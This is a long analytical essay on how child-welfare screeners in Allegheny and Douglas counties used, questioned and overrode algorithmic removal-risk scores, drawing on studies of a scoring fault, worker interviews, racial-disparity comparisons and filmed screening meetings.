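Workers' behavior did change when the tool arrived. Fogliato and colleagues report that the share of families screened in rose from 65% to 77% among those whose correct removal score was 18 or more, and fell from 61% to 49% among everyone else. De-Arteaga and colleagues analyzed a different selection of referrals and found a similar rise for the highest-risk families, from 58% to 71%, beginning in the month the tool was introduced.

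In the regression, nearly all of this change occurs at the threshold for the default rule. Below it, each extra point on the correct score had about the same association with the decision as before, although further checks suggested that the association had strengthened somewhat among higher scores. The rule itself does not seem to explain the change. Because of the fault, many families who should have had the mandatory flag did not get it, and workers screened them in at about the same high rate as those who did.

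Fogliato and colleagues suggest two explanations. Most of the families without a flag still had fairly high displayed scores, which could have influenced the decision. The tool may also have led screeners to pay more attention to family history, even when the score was wrong. Grimon and Mills suspect the same shift of attention in Colorado. This second explanation would also explain why workers coped so well with the fault, since the families with underestimated scores often had a history to find.

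### When a score is too high

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine despite available evidence that it is wrong. In screening, this could mean dismissing a family because of a low score or investigating one because of a high score. The Allegheny workers show little sign of the first mistake, but they may have made the second when the software displayed a mandatory flag.

Fogliato and colleagues estimate that a mistaken flag multiplied the odds of an investigation by about 2.4. The investigations that followed were much less likely to lead to services. With only 41 referrals, neither result met the strict significance threshold they had set, and they describe the finding as a hint.

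It makes sense that screeners would override low scores more readily than high ones. A screener can simply recommend an investigation despite a low score, but needs a supervisor's agreement to override a mandatory flag. It is also easier to find a record the software missed than to become confident that a family has no problem. And a worker who fears missing an endangered child has more reason to question a low score.

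The closest comparison Fogliato and colleagues found comes from criminal courts in Maryland, where officials sometimes miscalculated the recommended sentence. Judges tended to disregard recommendations that were mistakenly high, but became more lenient when the recommendation for a violent offense was mistakenly low. The screeners, if anything, were swayed more by scores that were too high, so people who can correct errors in one direction may not be equally good at correcting errors in the other.

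De-Arteaga and colleagues offer several reasons for the screeners' success. Screeners could open the original records and had time to inspect them, and many had learned the job before the tool existed. The tool also didn't explain its scores. If it had listed the facts it used, a screener might have noticed a value wrongly recorded as zero, or might have trusted the list and never opened the records.

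The time screeners have may matter most when applying the result elsewhere. A screener who spends half an hour on a referral can find five earlier reports that the software missed, but a team with only fifteen minutes might not. Under the weighting model, that team would also rely more on the score. The Allegheny evidence therefore comes from conditions in which a wrong score should do relatively little damage.

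### New and senior screeners

If workers coped with the fault because they had learned to make decisions without a score, newer workers should have coped less well. Cheng and Chouldechova tested this with 28,736 referrals from December 2016 to December 2019. They divided the county's 76 screeners into three groups. The 11 senior screeners had handled at least 300 referrals both before and after the tool was introduced. The 16 junior screeners had started after its introduction and handled at least 300. The other 49 were temporary or occasional screeners. The three groups received referrals with nearly identical average scores.

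Junior screeners' decisions followed the score more closely than senior screeners' did. For otherwise similar referrals, each extra point on the displayed score was associated with an increase in the chance of an investigation of 1.1 percentage points for junior screeners and 0.8 points for senior screeners. Senior screeners also screened in more families overall. Based on Cheng and Chouldechova's estimates, the gap was almost 10 percentage points at a score of 1 and about 4 points at a score of 20.

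The weighting model predicts this difference between junior and senior screeners if the junior screeners' own estimates are less precise, since they should then give the score more weight. But temporary screeners, who had the least practice, followed the score no more closely than senior ones. Cheng and Chouldechova suggest that temporary staff may have used the tool too rarely to rely on it. The difference between junior and senior screeners is also modest, about six percentage points across the entire scale. Supervisors said they sometimes gave more complex cases to experienced staff, and the available records may not fully capture this.

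Experience did not predict who compensated for wrong scores. Among referrals without a mandatory flag, a score that was too low was associated with a higher chance of investigation, by 13.8 percentage points for senior screeners, 14.8 for junior screeners and 14.0 for temporary ones. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. Junior screeners had never done this job without a score, so compensating for errors does not seem to require experience of screening without one. Access to the original records is a more plausible explanation for why screeners compensated, because all three groups had it.

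Cheng and Chouldechova had no good measure of actual maltreatment, so they could not say whether senior screeners made better decisions than the others. Senior screeners may have recognized dangers that others missed, or may have investigated too readily.

Their estimates also suggest that decisions followed the score much more closely after the county fixed the fault. With the same adjustments for the type of referral, each extra point on the score was associated with a rise in the chance of an investigation of about 0.6 percentage points while the fault lasted and 1.9 percentage points afterwards. Workers may have come to trust a score that matched the files more often. But the county had also introduced the second version of the tool two months before the repair, and a correct score would agree more often with a screener's own reading of the file even if the screener ignored the score.

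### Before and after the tool

Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince asked whether the tool had improved decisions. The county had decided against a randomized trial, mainly for practical reasons, so the researchers compared about 31,000 children referred between January 2015 and July 2016 with about 34,000 referred between December 2016 and May 2018. They left out the first four months after the launch, when the tool produced a score only if the county already had a record of one of the children. Many babies whose parents had long histories therefore got no score.

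A screen-in counted as accurate if the investigation led to further action, such as services for the family, or if someone reported the child again within 60 days. A screen-out counted as accurate if nobody reported the child again within 60 days.

| | Before the tool | After the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate screen-ins, as a share of all screen-ins | 42.85% | 46.61% |
| Accurate screen-outs, as a share of all screen-outs | 85.02% | 84.25% |
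| Children screened in, as a share of all children referred | 48.23% | 46.19% |

A simple comparison of averages can mislead if the figures were already rising or falling. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince therefore also used an interrupted time series, which projects the earlier trend forward and measures the departure from it. In simplified form, the model is

accuracy in month t = a + bt + c·A + d·A·m + error,

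where A is 0 before the tool and 1 afterwards, and m is the number of months since the tool's introduction. The coefficient c measures the immediate jump, and d measures the change in the monthly trend. The full model has extra terms for a change in state law at the end of 2014.

Screen-in accuracy jumped by 10.2 percentage points (95% interval 7.2 to 13.2) when the tool was introduced. It then fell by 0.47 points a month, compared with 0.19 before. These estimates imply that accuracy started at roughly 51% and had fallen to about 44% by the spring of 2018, close to the average before the tool. If the earlier trend had continued, accuracy would have been 38% or 39% by then, so the estimated advantage had shrunk from about ten points to six.

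The fading is uncertain. The change in trend was −0.28 points a month, with an interval from −0.66 to +0.10, so accuracy may have been declining no faster than before. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince do not identify a cause, but they point out that busy months can leave screeners less time for each call and could make their decisions less accurate. Call volume may have played a part, since the number of children referred each month rose from about 1,600 to 1,900.

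The adjusted estimates amount to about 24 additional accurate screen-ins and about 11 additional inaccurate screen-outs a month, although the second figure could be due to chance. Screen-out accuracy fell most among children aged four to six. The county had just stopped requiring field screens for that age group, and that change may explain the decline better than the score does.

The share of children screened in had been falling before the county introduced the tool, and then largely stopped falling. The average share barely changed, but without the tool, workers might have investigated fewer families. The county had also hoped that a common score would make screeners' decisions more alike. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince found no significant change in consistency among the 11 screeners with enough referrals both before and after the tool's introduction, but with so few screeners, they could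 have detected only a large change.

The results are reasonable evidence that assistance helped screeners pick families who need services. They don't show how much of the gain came from the score, because the county introduced the default rule, the screeners' new role and the new policy on field screens at the same time. De-Arteaga and colleagues saw no sign of a policy change around the launch, but Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince list several that accompanied full implementation. Accuracy in this sense is also a weak measure of safety, because a child can suffer harm that nobody reports within 60 days, and offering services to a family does not prove that the child was in danger.

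### What happens at the threshold

Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince's second evaluation, *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (2023), covers the later version of the tool. Children under the high-risk protocol were screened in substantially more often. But the chance that a screened-in child's family would be accepted for services fell by 8 percentage points, whereas the first evaluation had found an increase in the share of screen-ins that led to further action.

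Acceptance may have declined because the stronger default drew in families whom screeners would have been right to leave alone, or because the county offered services less often for reasons unrelated to the tool. Acceptance also declined after reports of abuse, where the score plays no part in the decision to investigate. The county's 2024 review notes that the relative declines were similar, and that another study found an increase in the share of screened-in referrals that led to an open case. It calls the evidence on this point inconclusive.

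Whether a family receives services is an indirect measure of whether an investigation helps. *Child Maltreatment Investigations and Family Well-being* measures children's health instead, using a threshold at which families are "defaulted" into an investigation. Its regression discontinuity design compares children just above the threshold with those just below it. If the two groups are otherwise alike, any difference in their later health comes from the default and the extra investigations it causes. Children just above the threshold had fewer injuries and more preventive care in the two months after the referral.

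This result is encouraging for default rules because it concerns the benefit of an investigation, which a risk score does not estimate. But it applies only to families who were close to the threshold and were treated differently because of the default. It doesn't show what an investigation would do for a family with a much higher score, or for one that a supervisor would have screened out anyway.

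Fogliato and colleagues considered the same design for Allegheny and rejected it. Many of the model's inputs are counts and yes-or-no facts, so its estimates do not rise smoothly, and one extra fact can move a family across the threshold. Families on either side may therefore differ in ways that matter. This is a serious objection for the first version of the tool. How serious it is elsewhere depends on how finely a model's scores vary near the threshold.

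### Which cases the rules leave to people

Default rules for extreme scores sort families by score, and a borderline case can have any score, so the rules don't reliably leave the clear cases to the model and the difficult ones to people. The Allegheny studies also don't show that people judge best in the middle of the scale. A mid-range score means only that the family's records give little reason to lean either way, so workers have to rely more on what they know about the current allegation.

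Workers can also have "broken leg" information about a family with an extreme score, meaning an important fact that the score doesn't take into account. Unlike a binding rule, a default rule lets them use that information, though doing so takes some extra effort.

Under the weighting model, a default is likely to change borderline decisions about families with high scores but not confident ones. Suppose workers override a preset screen-in only if their final estimate is more than 0.5 below the line, because a smaller doubt is not worth taking to a supervisor. A worker whose estimate is −0.3 now lets the investigation go ahead, while one whose estimate is −1.5 still screens the family out. These decisions are close to the best ones under the weighting model, and the software does not need a measure of how unsure the worker is.

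A default that workers can override works only if confident workers are usually right. The 39% of mandatory referrals that workers screened out could include both wise exceptions and serious mistakes. The county's 2019 summary mentions children aged four to six with high scores whom workers screened out and the county later investigated after another report. Such cases show that some overrides deserve a second look, but not how common the bad ones are. In 2024 the county said it planned to give screeners feedback on when their overrides tend to improve decisions and when they make them worse.

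The high-risk protocol also hides the score, so a worker cannot tell an 18 from a 20. If the chance of removal rises most steeply near the top of the scale, as it does in Grimon and Mills's county, Allegheny hides the score in the range where a one-point difference is most informative. But workers who see only an alert can't mistake a rank of 20 for near-certainty.

The fault mostly made scores too low, and workers compensated by investigating many families whom the tool ranked near the bottom. They could do this without an override in the first version of the tool, because its only default rule applied to high scores. If the same fault occurred under today's low-risk protocol, the software would preset a screen-out for some of those families, and a supervisor would have to reverse it.

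## When Allegheny workers say they use the score, and what it would do alone

The weighting model predicts that a score will matter most to workers who are unsure or hurried. Some Allegheny workers say this is when they use it. The evidence comes mainly from one set of interviews with 13 people, only one of whom mentioned being in a hurry.

### Thirteen people in one office

*Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) describes two visits to the county's screening office in July 2021, when researchers spent about 37.5 hours watching and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors. The screeners took 32 calls while the researchers watched, and seven of these led to a recommendation made with the score. Two supervisors made 14 decisions in an hour and a half.

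Eight of the 13 workers, including all four supervisors, said the score helped them when they were unsure or short of time. One supervisor said a high score settles referrals that seem "iffy". Another gave physical discipline of a child as an example of a referral that is not straightforward. A screener found the score useful when a caller complained about a dirty house, because a real risk was hard to tell from a difference in values. Only one person, also a screener, mentioned time pressure, and said they usually followed the tool more "if you're in a hurry".

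Several people said they use the score in close calls, but only one mentioned using it for hurried decisions. The others may also rely on it when rushed, since interviewees don't mention everything they do.

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, also report interviews with nine screeners and four supervisors from two visits to the same office that month. The two papers share most of their authors and appear to describe the same 13 people, so they shouldn't count as two independent sources. Cheng and colleagues add that unsure workers also ask each other. Supervisors talk over difficult referrals, and screeners in nearby cubicles overhear and join in, so the score is only one of the things that might settle a close call.

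Workers found mid-range scores much less useful. Kawakami and colleagues report that workers generally disregarded scores between about 10 and 14, which the software displays in yellow. Cheng and colleagues report that five screeners and one supervisor said they didn't know what these scores meant or didn't find them helpful. This is roughly what the weighting model predicts, but it means the score doesn't help with some of the close calls where workers say they want it.

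### What the county's surveys asked

The county had also paid for an evaluation of how it introduced the tool. The consultants, Hornby Zeller Associates, surveyed 16 of the 21 call screeners in September 2016, about two months after the launch, and 18 screeners several months later. *Allegheny County Predictive Risk Modeling Tool Implementation* (2018) reports how often the screeners said they used the tool to inform a recommendation, excluding mandatory referrals.

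| | First survey | Second survey |
|---|---|---|
| Always or almost always | 7 | 7 |
| Sometimes | 4 | 6 |
| Rarely or never | 5 | 5 |

The consultants did not ask when screeners used the score, so the surveys can't show whether it mattered more in close or hurried decisions. Three of the screeners who didn't use it said they had already formed a recommendation by the time they ran the tool. Many respondents liked that the score helped validate their decision, which suggests it often made them more confident without changing what they did.

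The report mentions borderline cases once, when a member of the county's staff says the tool should help with them especially. This was an expectation, not an account of use. Hornby Zeller Associates immediately add that the county wanted workers to use the tool for every referral it covers. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe a narrower purpose, to help identify high-risk cases when the information from the call is insufficient or inconclusive. Workers who say they use the score when they are unsure may partly be repeating what they learned about its purpose.

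In the surveys, 11 of 18 screeners said that they rarely or never went back to search the records more thoroughly after seeing a high score, mostly because they had already searched. If the tool made workers pay more attention to family history, it probably did so before the score appeared. Several screeners also complained that the score took a long time to generate and that the system sometimes timed out, which was another obstacle for hurried workers.

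### Pressure to agree

Workers had reasons other than uncertainty to follow the score. Some told Kawakami and colleagues about monthly meetings where the county's analysts discussed how often workers overrode mandatory screen-ins. Workers knew of no official limit on overrides, but sensed that in some months they had exceeded an unspoken one. One supervisor described helping screeners decide whether they had to follow a high score despite a low-risk allegation, because "you don't want to be accused of not using the tool". Some workers said they sometimes followed the score against their own judgment.

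To override a mandatory screen-in, workers also had to write an explanation. The designers wanted this to make workers reflect, but workers found it tedious and doubted that anyone used what they wrote. Some who had questioned a score received replies explaining why it was right. Workers believed they disagreed with the tool less often than they used to.

One supervisor also faced pressure to screen referrals out. Investigators, who never see the score, sometimes complained about referrals that the supervisor had screened in only because of the high-risk protocol. The researchers watched this supervisor screen out a referral with a score of 13 to avoid burdening the investigators. Workload can therefore affect a decision even when the person making it has plenty of time.

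A worker who is confident that a family needs no visit may still investigate to avoid questions about overriding the score. This doesn't fit the idea that workers use the score mainly in close calls. In the weighting model, the worker faces an added penalty for disagreeing with a high score, and a large enough penalty can change even a confident decision.

### Why these accounts are weak evidence

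Workers can tell whether the score changed a decision only if they know what they would have decided without it. Some screeners said the score never changed their recommendations, but the researchers then watched one of them change a recommendation from screen-out to screen-in after seeing a high score. "I have to recommend it," the screener said, although the score was not high enough to trigger the mandatory rule.

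People can also overstate the score's influence. A supervisor who remembers an "iffy" referral and a high score may forget that the allegation already favoured an investigation. Close calls in which the score seemed decisive are probably easier to remember than routine referrals in which it had a small influence. Most of the statements describe what workers usually do, so nobody can check them against particular decisions.

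Workers also knew that managers were watching how often they disagreed with the score. Saying they consult it when unsure is a safe answer, because it shows respect for the tool without giving up professional judgment. The researchers promised anonymity and left participant labels off the most sensitive quotations, which should have helped workers speak candidly, but the interviews took place at work with the employer's cooperation.

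Agreement between worker and score doesn't prove that the score influenced the worker either, because workers can affect the score. They choose the type of allegation and enter the people involved. One participant avoided going "super crazy on allegations" in the form when this seemed likely to raise the score unfairly. Workers also ran the tool with and without a particular relative to see how the score changed, and bet on what a family's score would be. If a worker thinks a family is low-risk and fills in the form accordingly, a low score may partly reflect the worker's opinion.

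A better test would record the worker's decision and confidence before displaying the score. Allegheny came close to this, because screeners rated risk and safety before running the tool. One screener told Hornby Zeller Associates that they wanted the software to stop locking those ratings once the score appeared. If the county kept the ratings, researchers could check whether final decisions moved towards the score, and whether they moved more when the rating was near the middle. The ratings would be better evidence than screeners' memories, though they don't show how sure the screener was.

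### An algorithm-only rule

Even if workers cannot say when the score changes their decisions, researchers can compare those decisions with those the score alone would have produced. Cheng and colleagues did this to study racial gaps. They imagined a rule to investigate every child with a score of 15 or more and nobody else. They chose 15 because the software labels those scores as high risk, and because the rule would screen in about as many children as workers did.

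They applied the rule to 26,123 records for Black children and 21,623 for white children from August 2016 to May 2018, with one record for each child on each referral. They left out referrals where workers had no choice, and replaced the wrong scores from the software fault with corrected ones.

| Share of children screened in | Black | White | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 52.5% | 41.2% | 11.3 |
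| Workers with the score | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9.0 |
| Algorithm-only rule, same period | 71.0% | 50.9% | 20.0 |

With a threshold of 15, the rule would have more than doubled the gap that workers with the score produced. Cheng and colleagues found that workers produced a smaller gap than the rule at every threshold from 10 to 20, although the difference between them was smaller at most thresholds other than 15. If the county had investigated every child with a score of 10 or more, the gap would have been about 14 points.

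The comparison with the period before the tool is less reliable. The table shows a rise of about ten points for both groups, but Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince found almost no change in the share of children screened in. Cheng and colleagues counted every referral not labeled a screen-out as screened in and used somewhat different months, which may explain part of the difference. They also caution that the fall in the gap from 11.3 to 9 points may be unrelated to the tool.

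### Did workers correct the score's racial gap?

Cheng and colleagues suggest that workers narrowed the gap by considering each referral as a whole and adjusting for the score's errors. Nine of the 13 people they interviewed thought the tool overstated the risk for families with long official records and understated it for those with short ones. Black families tend to have longer records, so adjusting for this would narrow the gap even if workers ignored race. Five screeners also said they considered whether racial bias had affected what callers reported.

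The researchers saw some decisions of this kind. One screener wanted to screen out a family with a score of 20 because the child was already in custody, so an investigation would be no use. Another planned to override a preset screen-out because a mother was allegedly withholding her daughter's mental health medication. Both screeners had "broken leg" information, which a score can miss.

However, the figures don't show that workers were more lenient towards Black families. Workers screened out 22.3% of all Black children despite a score of 15 or more, compared with 17.6% of all white children, but more Black children had scores that high. Calculating the rates separately for high and lower scores, using Cheng and colleagues' counts, gives a different result.

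| Share that workers screened in | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Children with scores of 15 or more | 69% | 65% |
| Children with scores of 14 or less | 45% | 40% |

Within each group, workers screened in Black children slightly more often, possibly because Black children's scores were higher even within these broad groups. But the gap was smaller than under the rule because workers followed the score loosely, not because they were more lenient with Black families at the same level of risk.

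A smaller gap alone doesn't show that workers' disagreements with the rule were wise, because random disagreements would narrow it too. Workers disagreed in about 36% of cases. They clearly weren't deciding at random, but if they had reversed the rule's decisions at random that often, the gap would have fallen from 20 points to less than 6.

The gap also doesn't show how much of the difference was unjustified. If more of the Black children in these referrals were in danger, a higher rate of investigation could be right. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this and leave separating warranted from unwarranted differences to future research.

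### Was the rule more accurate?

Cheng and colleagues also compared accuracy. They counted a screen-in as correct if the child entered foster care within two years or someone reported the child again within two months, and a screen-out as correct if neither happened. By this measure, the rule alone was right for 51.0% of children and workers with the score were right for 46.5%, which would rule out complementarity.

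But the measure is a poor guide to good screening. By this measure, an agency that investigated nobody would have been right for about 78% of these children, because most of them neither entered care nor had another report so soon. The measure also gives both kinds of mistake equal weight and counts an investigation that helps a family as a mistake.

It also cannot show what investigators would have found about children whom workers screened out but the rule would have screened in. Workers told the researchers that they wanted to know whether there was food in the house, whether a child felt unsafe, or whether a parent was using drugs, and were not trying to predict removal or another report.

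### Is the comparison only hypothetical?

County leaders say they never let the tool decide by itself. In *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) call Cheng and colleagues' exercise "purely theoretical" because the county did not design the tool for use without human supervision.

This objection is fair against anyone who treats the 20-point gap as an effect of the tool. Allegheny never screened a family under that rule. Judging the county's decision to adopt the tool requires comparing what workers did with the tool to what they would have done without it.

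The hypothetical comparison is still useful despite this objection. Critics worry that a county short of money might automate screening, and the comparison estimates what could happen to racial gaps if it did. It also helps to show how much the result depends on workers being free to disagree with the score. Default rules already partly automate screening. Based on the corrected scores, 36.9% of Black children and 22.5% of white children met the condition for a mandatory screen-in. If workers stopped overriding those defaults, the rules would decide these cases, as the comparison assumes.

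### What changed once workers had the tool

Rittenhouse and colleagues compared racial gaps before and after the county introduced the tool. An earlier version, Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan's working paper *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (2024), covers 79,725 referrals from January 2010 to September 2019, excluding those the law required the county to investigate. They counted a referral as Black if it named at least one Black child. In simplified form, their model is

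chance of screening in = a + b·Black + c·After + d·(Black × After) + error,

where Black and After are each 1 or 0. The coefficient b is the racial gap before the tool, and d is the change in that gap. The method removes any change that affected both groups equally, such as a general increase in caution, but assumes that nothing else would have changed the gap. Some versions of the model also adjust for the allegation, the type of caller, the children's ages, and any mention of drugs or alcohol, partly because the opioid crisis mainly affected white communities.

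Before the tool, workers screened in a share of Black referrals that was 10.9 percentage points higher than the share of white referrals. This gap fell by 3.3 points (95% interval roughly 1.9 to 4.8), as the Black share fell by about four points and the white share barely changed. Among otherwise similar referrals with the same risk score, the gap had been 6.4 points and fell by 3.1.

The largest change was among referrals with scores of 18 to 20, where the gap fell by 6.0 points, or about two thirds. Workers became more likely to screen in these families, especially white families. The overall gap narrowed sharply in the year the county introduced the tool, then widened again, but the reduction among high-scoring referrals lasted.

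Rittenhouse and colleagues think the default rule for high scores was an important reason. That is plausible, but De-Arteaga and colleagues' study of the software fault gives some reason to doubt it, because workers screened in the highest-risk families at much the same rate whatever score the tool displayed.

The gap in removals also narrowed, by 1.7 percentage points. Before the tool, Black referrals were about 3.5 points more likely to lead to a child's removal within three months. Here the researchers could use abuse referrals as a comparison group, because the county investigates all of them whatever the score. This makes the result more convincing but less precise, and it was significant only at the 10% level.

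Rittenhouse and colleagues argue that narrowing the gap did not harm children. They counted a screen-out as a mistake if a child entered foster care within six months, and a screen-in as a mistake if no child did. Mistaken screen-outs fell from 3.0% to 2.7% of Black referrals and from 1.5% to 1.2% of white ones. Mistaken screen-ins also fell slightly for both groups, although they rose among the highest-scoring families. These results are encouraging, but they don't show that children were safer, because the tool predicts removal into foster care. Decisions that follow it more closely should therefore look better when researchers judge them by removals.

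Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan helped build the tool under contract to the county and continued to work with the county on other projects. They disclose this and say the county did not commission the analysis. Their ties to the county and the tool are still a good reason to want replication by people with no stake in the result.

### How a more unequal score can narrow the gap

A score with a 20-point gap can reduce the gap in workers' decisions even if that gap was only 11 points without the score. An invented example shows how. Suppose 60% of Black families and 40% of white families have high scores. The first two columns of figures show how often workers investigate Black and white families at each score level.

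| | High score, Black / white | Low score, Black / white | All families, Black / white | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 60% / 50% | 45% / 40% | 54% / 44% | 10 |
| Workers with the tool | 65% / 65% | 30% / 30% | 51% / 44% | 7 |
| Algorithm-only rule | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% | 60% / 40% | 20 |

Before the tool, workers treated Black and white families differently even when they had the same score. The tool leads workers to treat families with the same score alike, which narrows the racial gap in investigations. But workers still investigate some families with low scores and don't investigate some with high ones, so their decisions don't reproduce the full difference in scores between Black and white families. In Allegheny the change was only partial, as the gap among referrals with the same score fell by about half.

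Both studies can therefore be right. Rittenhouse and colleagues estimate the effect of giving workers the tool, which is the difference between the first two rows. Cheng and colleagues compare the last two rows, which shows the effect of keeping workers in the decision. The studies' actual figures don't match exactly because one team counted children and the other counted referrals, and they used different years and versions of the score.

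The example also suggests how pressure against overrides could widen the gap between Black and white families. Suppose managers pushed workers to follow the score until they investigated 90% of families with high scores and 10% of those with low ones. Workers would still treat Black and white families with the same score alike, but the overall gap would rise to 16 points, wider than before the tool was introduced.

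## Recorded meetings and a randomized trial in Douglas County

The Allegheny interviews depended on what workers remembered about using the score. In Douglas County, Colorado, researchers could study the discussions directly because the county filmed screening meetings during a randomized trial of a new tool. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analyzed transcripts of 41 meetings in which teams of caseworkers discussed 207 referrals. Only some of the teams could see a risk score.

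Douglas County is a wealthy suburb of Denver that had about 346,000 residents in 2018 and a poverty rate of 3.7%. Its tool uses 460 facts from child protection and public benefits records to estimate the chance that a child will be removed from home within two years. The developers fitted the model to records from the rest of metropolitan Denver. When the researchers collected their data, a child with a score of 20 had an estimated 35% chance of removal, and a child with a score below 9 had less than a 5% chance.

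### The score comes last

Two or three teams meet each morning to review the previous day's referrals. Each has at least one supervisor and two caseworkers, and the members change daily. They first look up the family's earlier contact with child protection and the parents' court records. Then they read the new report and discuss it until they reach a decision. Teams with access to the score open it only after that, and then choose whether to change their decision.

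*Implementing a Child Welfare Decision Aide in Douglas County* (Vaithianathan, Dinh and colleagues, 2019) describes a four-week test that the county ran before the trial. Teams at first saw the score before discussing the family, and later saw it only after making a preliminary decision. Showing the score first might have saved time and made teams less likely to look only for evidence that confirmed their first impression. The worry was that a team that saw a high score at the start would screen the family in without further thought.

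Showing the score last helps researchers, because the team commits to a decision first and any change of mind is easy to spot. It also gives the score little chance to change the decision. By the time team members see the score, they have read much of the history behind it, and in the weighting model this overlap can reduce the best weight on the score to zero. The main part they have not read is the benefits records, since their own searches covered child protection and court records.

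Staff had expected more from the score. In mock meetings about three months before the launch, they worked through recent referrals, made their decisions and then saw the scores. They agreed strongly that the scores helped them look beyond the allegation, and several times people described how their thinking would have differed without the score. But the developers had included referrals where the score didn't match the county's past decision, so staff had many surprising scores to discuss.

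### Twelve minutes for each family

The teams spent an average of 12.15 minutes on a referral, but the time ranged from 1 minute to 40.

| | Average minutes | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Family history | 3.06 | 2.86 |
| Current report | 4.51 | 2.67 |
| First deliberation | 2.84 | 3.49 |
| Whole referral | 12.15 | 5.57 |

The three stages add up to about 10.4 minutes, which leaves less than two for everything else, including the score.

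When a discussion was short, it was usually because the referral was easy, not because the team was hurried. In the few referrals that took less than five minutes, neither the parents nor the children had a record, and the allegations concerned only past behavior or fell clearly below the legal threshold. Discussion time is therefore a poor measure of time pressure, and the transcripts can't show whether a score helps most when workers are short of time.

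The tool relied on a state system that matched names overnight, so the score arrived the day after the call, too late for any referral that needed an immediate response. Some referrals that came in after 5 p.m. also had no score in time for the next day's meeting.

Most referrals left the teams with ambiguous information. Callers often did not know or mention important details. Divorces and custody disputes made it hard to judge whether a parent was telling the truth. Some families had such long histories that workers struggled to find the parts relevant to the new allegation. Even when the facts were fairly clear, the team had to judge whether they were serious enough to justify an investigation.

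A risk score could help with the long histories because it condenses them into a number. It would help much less when a caller is untrustworthy or a detail about last night is missing. More time in the meeting would not have solved those problems either, so uncertainty and time pressure are separate problems that may need different remedies.

### When the score agreed

When a team strongly favored screening a family out and then saw a low score, or strongly favored screening one in and saw a high score, the members noted the match and moved on. One worker said a low score "sounds about right", and another explained that if the score supports your decision, "you're good".

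Eiermann and colleagues never saw a team question a score that agreed with its decision. That is understandable in a busy meeting, but the teams were applying a double standard. Workers knew that a family with no history tends to get a low score whatever is happening at home, so a low score is also weak evidence for a decision the team has already made to screen such a family out. A score that agrees with the team can make workers more confident than they should be, and this would not be visible in the transcripts, which would record only a quick decision.

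### When the score was in the middle

Teams mostly ignored mid-range scores. In one especially complex referral, the team could not decide whether the evidence justified an investigation, so they looked at the score. It was 8, and one member said this was "probably about how we're feeling". Another worker called a score of 12 "a very neutral number", and a third called scores near the middle "useless".

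The team wanted help with the complex referral, a borderline case that happened to have a mid-range score, but the score didn't help them decide. Allegheny workers told interviewers much the same about scores between about 10 and 14, but the Douglas County evidence comes from workers reacting to actual referrals.

The teams could have made more use of scores in the middle of the scale. Their screen showed the estimated chance of removal for each score, so they could have agreed on a level of risk above which they would favor investigating and compared each family's risk with it. They discussed only the score itself, from 1 to 20. Eiermann and colleagues suggest that workers may have overlooked the percentages, or seen little reason to consider them because they change only moderately around the middle of the scale.

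The neutral point may have been below the middle of the scale. According to Vaithianathan and colleagues, the county had historically screened out 30% to 40% of its referrals. If the tool spread referrals evenly across the scale, a score of 7 or 8 would be neutral, and a 12 would be mild evidence for screening in. Mild evidence rarely changes a decision, so the teams probably lost little by ignoring it. They lost most in referrals like the complex one, where the members were evenly balanced and mild evidence could have decided the matter. In that referral, though, the score of 8 was close to neutral.

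### When the score disagreed

Teams talked about the score most when it surprised them. Workers often had a number in mind before they saw the score, and some made a game of guessing it. In one meeting a worker guessed 8 and, after hearing that the family's history was "not too bad", decided to "stick with 8". When a score did not fit their view of the family, workers usually explained why the tool might have produced it and then kept their decision.

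Many of the explanations concerned families' histories. One team screened out a family with a score of 19 because the earlier reports and the concerns about a parent's substance use were in the past, and the agency had already investigated them. Another team was going to investigate a child's injury from a fight with the mother whatever the score. A worker guessed that the score would have been 1 without the family's record.

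Workers also pointed to facts the model lacked. They justified four screen-outs by saying that the family was already in contact with a social worker or that the parents had already been referred to a substance abuse counselor. In another referral, they thought the score reflected old allegations against a biological parent, although the child was staying overnight with a new step-parent. Such facts are "broken leg" information, and a team that ignored them would have made worse decisions.

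Other explanations rested on mistakes about the tool. Workers speculated that it was especially sensitive to parents' drinking, and in one referral they attributed a high score to "the alcohol" even though the parents had reportedly been sober for two weeks. The tool used neither the current report nor parents' criminal records, so the drinking could have raised the score only if it was reflected in older records. Another worker reasoned that a score was probably low because the family's only history was a drunk-driving charge, which the tool would not have counted.

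Whether a team was right to set a score aside depends on what it knew about the family, and it could be right even if it misunderstood how the tool works. If the members had already weighed the family's history, they had good reason to give the score little further weight. The timing of their objections is more concerning. The workers looked for flaws in the score only after it differed from their own judgment, and people who look for objections to an unwelcome number usually find some.

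### Two decisions that changed

Eiermann and colleagues found only two referrals in which a high score changed the outcome.

The first referral alleged physical abuse but lacked crucial information. The team had decided to screen it out before seeing its score of 16. One member then urged the others to take the uncertainty seriously. The child had cuts that could have come from scratching, but nobody could rule out abuse. The worker said the cuts left them "on the fence."

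The second contained an allegation of sexual abuse. The team had decided to screen it out because the child already had another open referral. After seeing a score of 20, a worker was no longer comfortable with that decision and said somebody needed to talk to the family. The team told the colleagues responsible for the open referral about the new concerns and proposed a single investigation covering both.

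Both cases fit the idea of a borderline case with an extreme score. In the first, the worker said the decision was close, and a score of 16 is in the top quarter of the scale. The second is less obvious, because nobody seems to have thought the allegation was minor. The team doubted whether a second referral would achieve anything while an earlier one was still open, and members were unsure enough about this for the highest possible score to sway them.

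Teams changed a decision only when they were unsure and the score was extreme. One team that kept its decision was unsure, but its score of 8 was not extreme. Another team screened out a family with an extreme score of 19, but its members were confident that the agency had already dealt with the problem.

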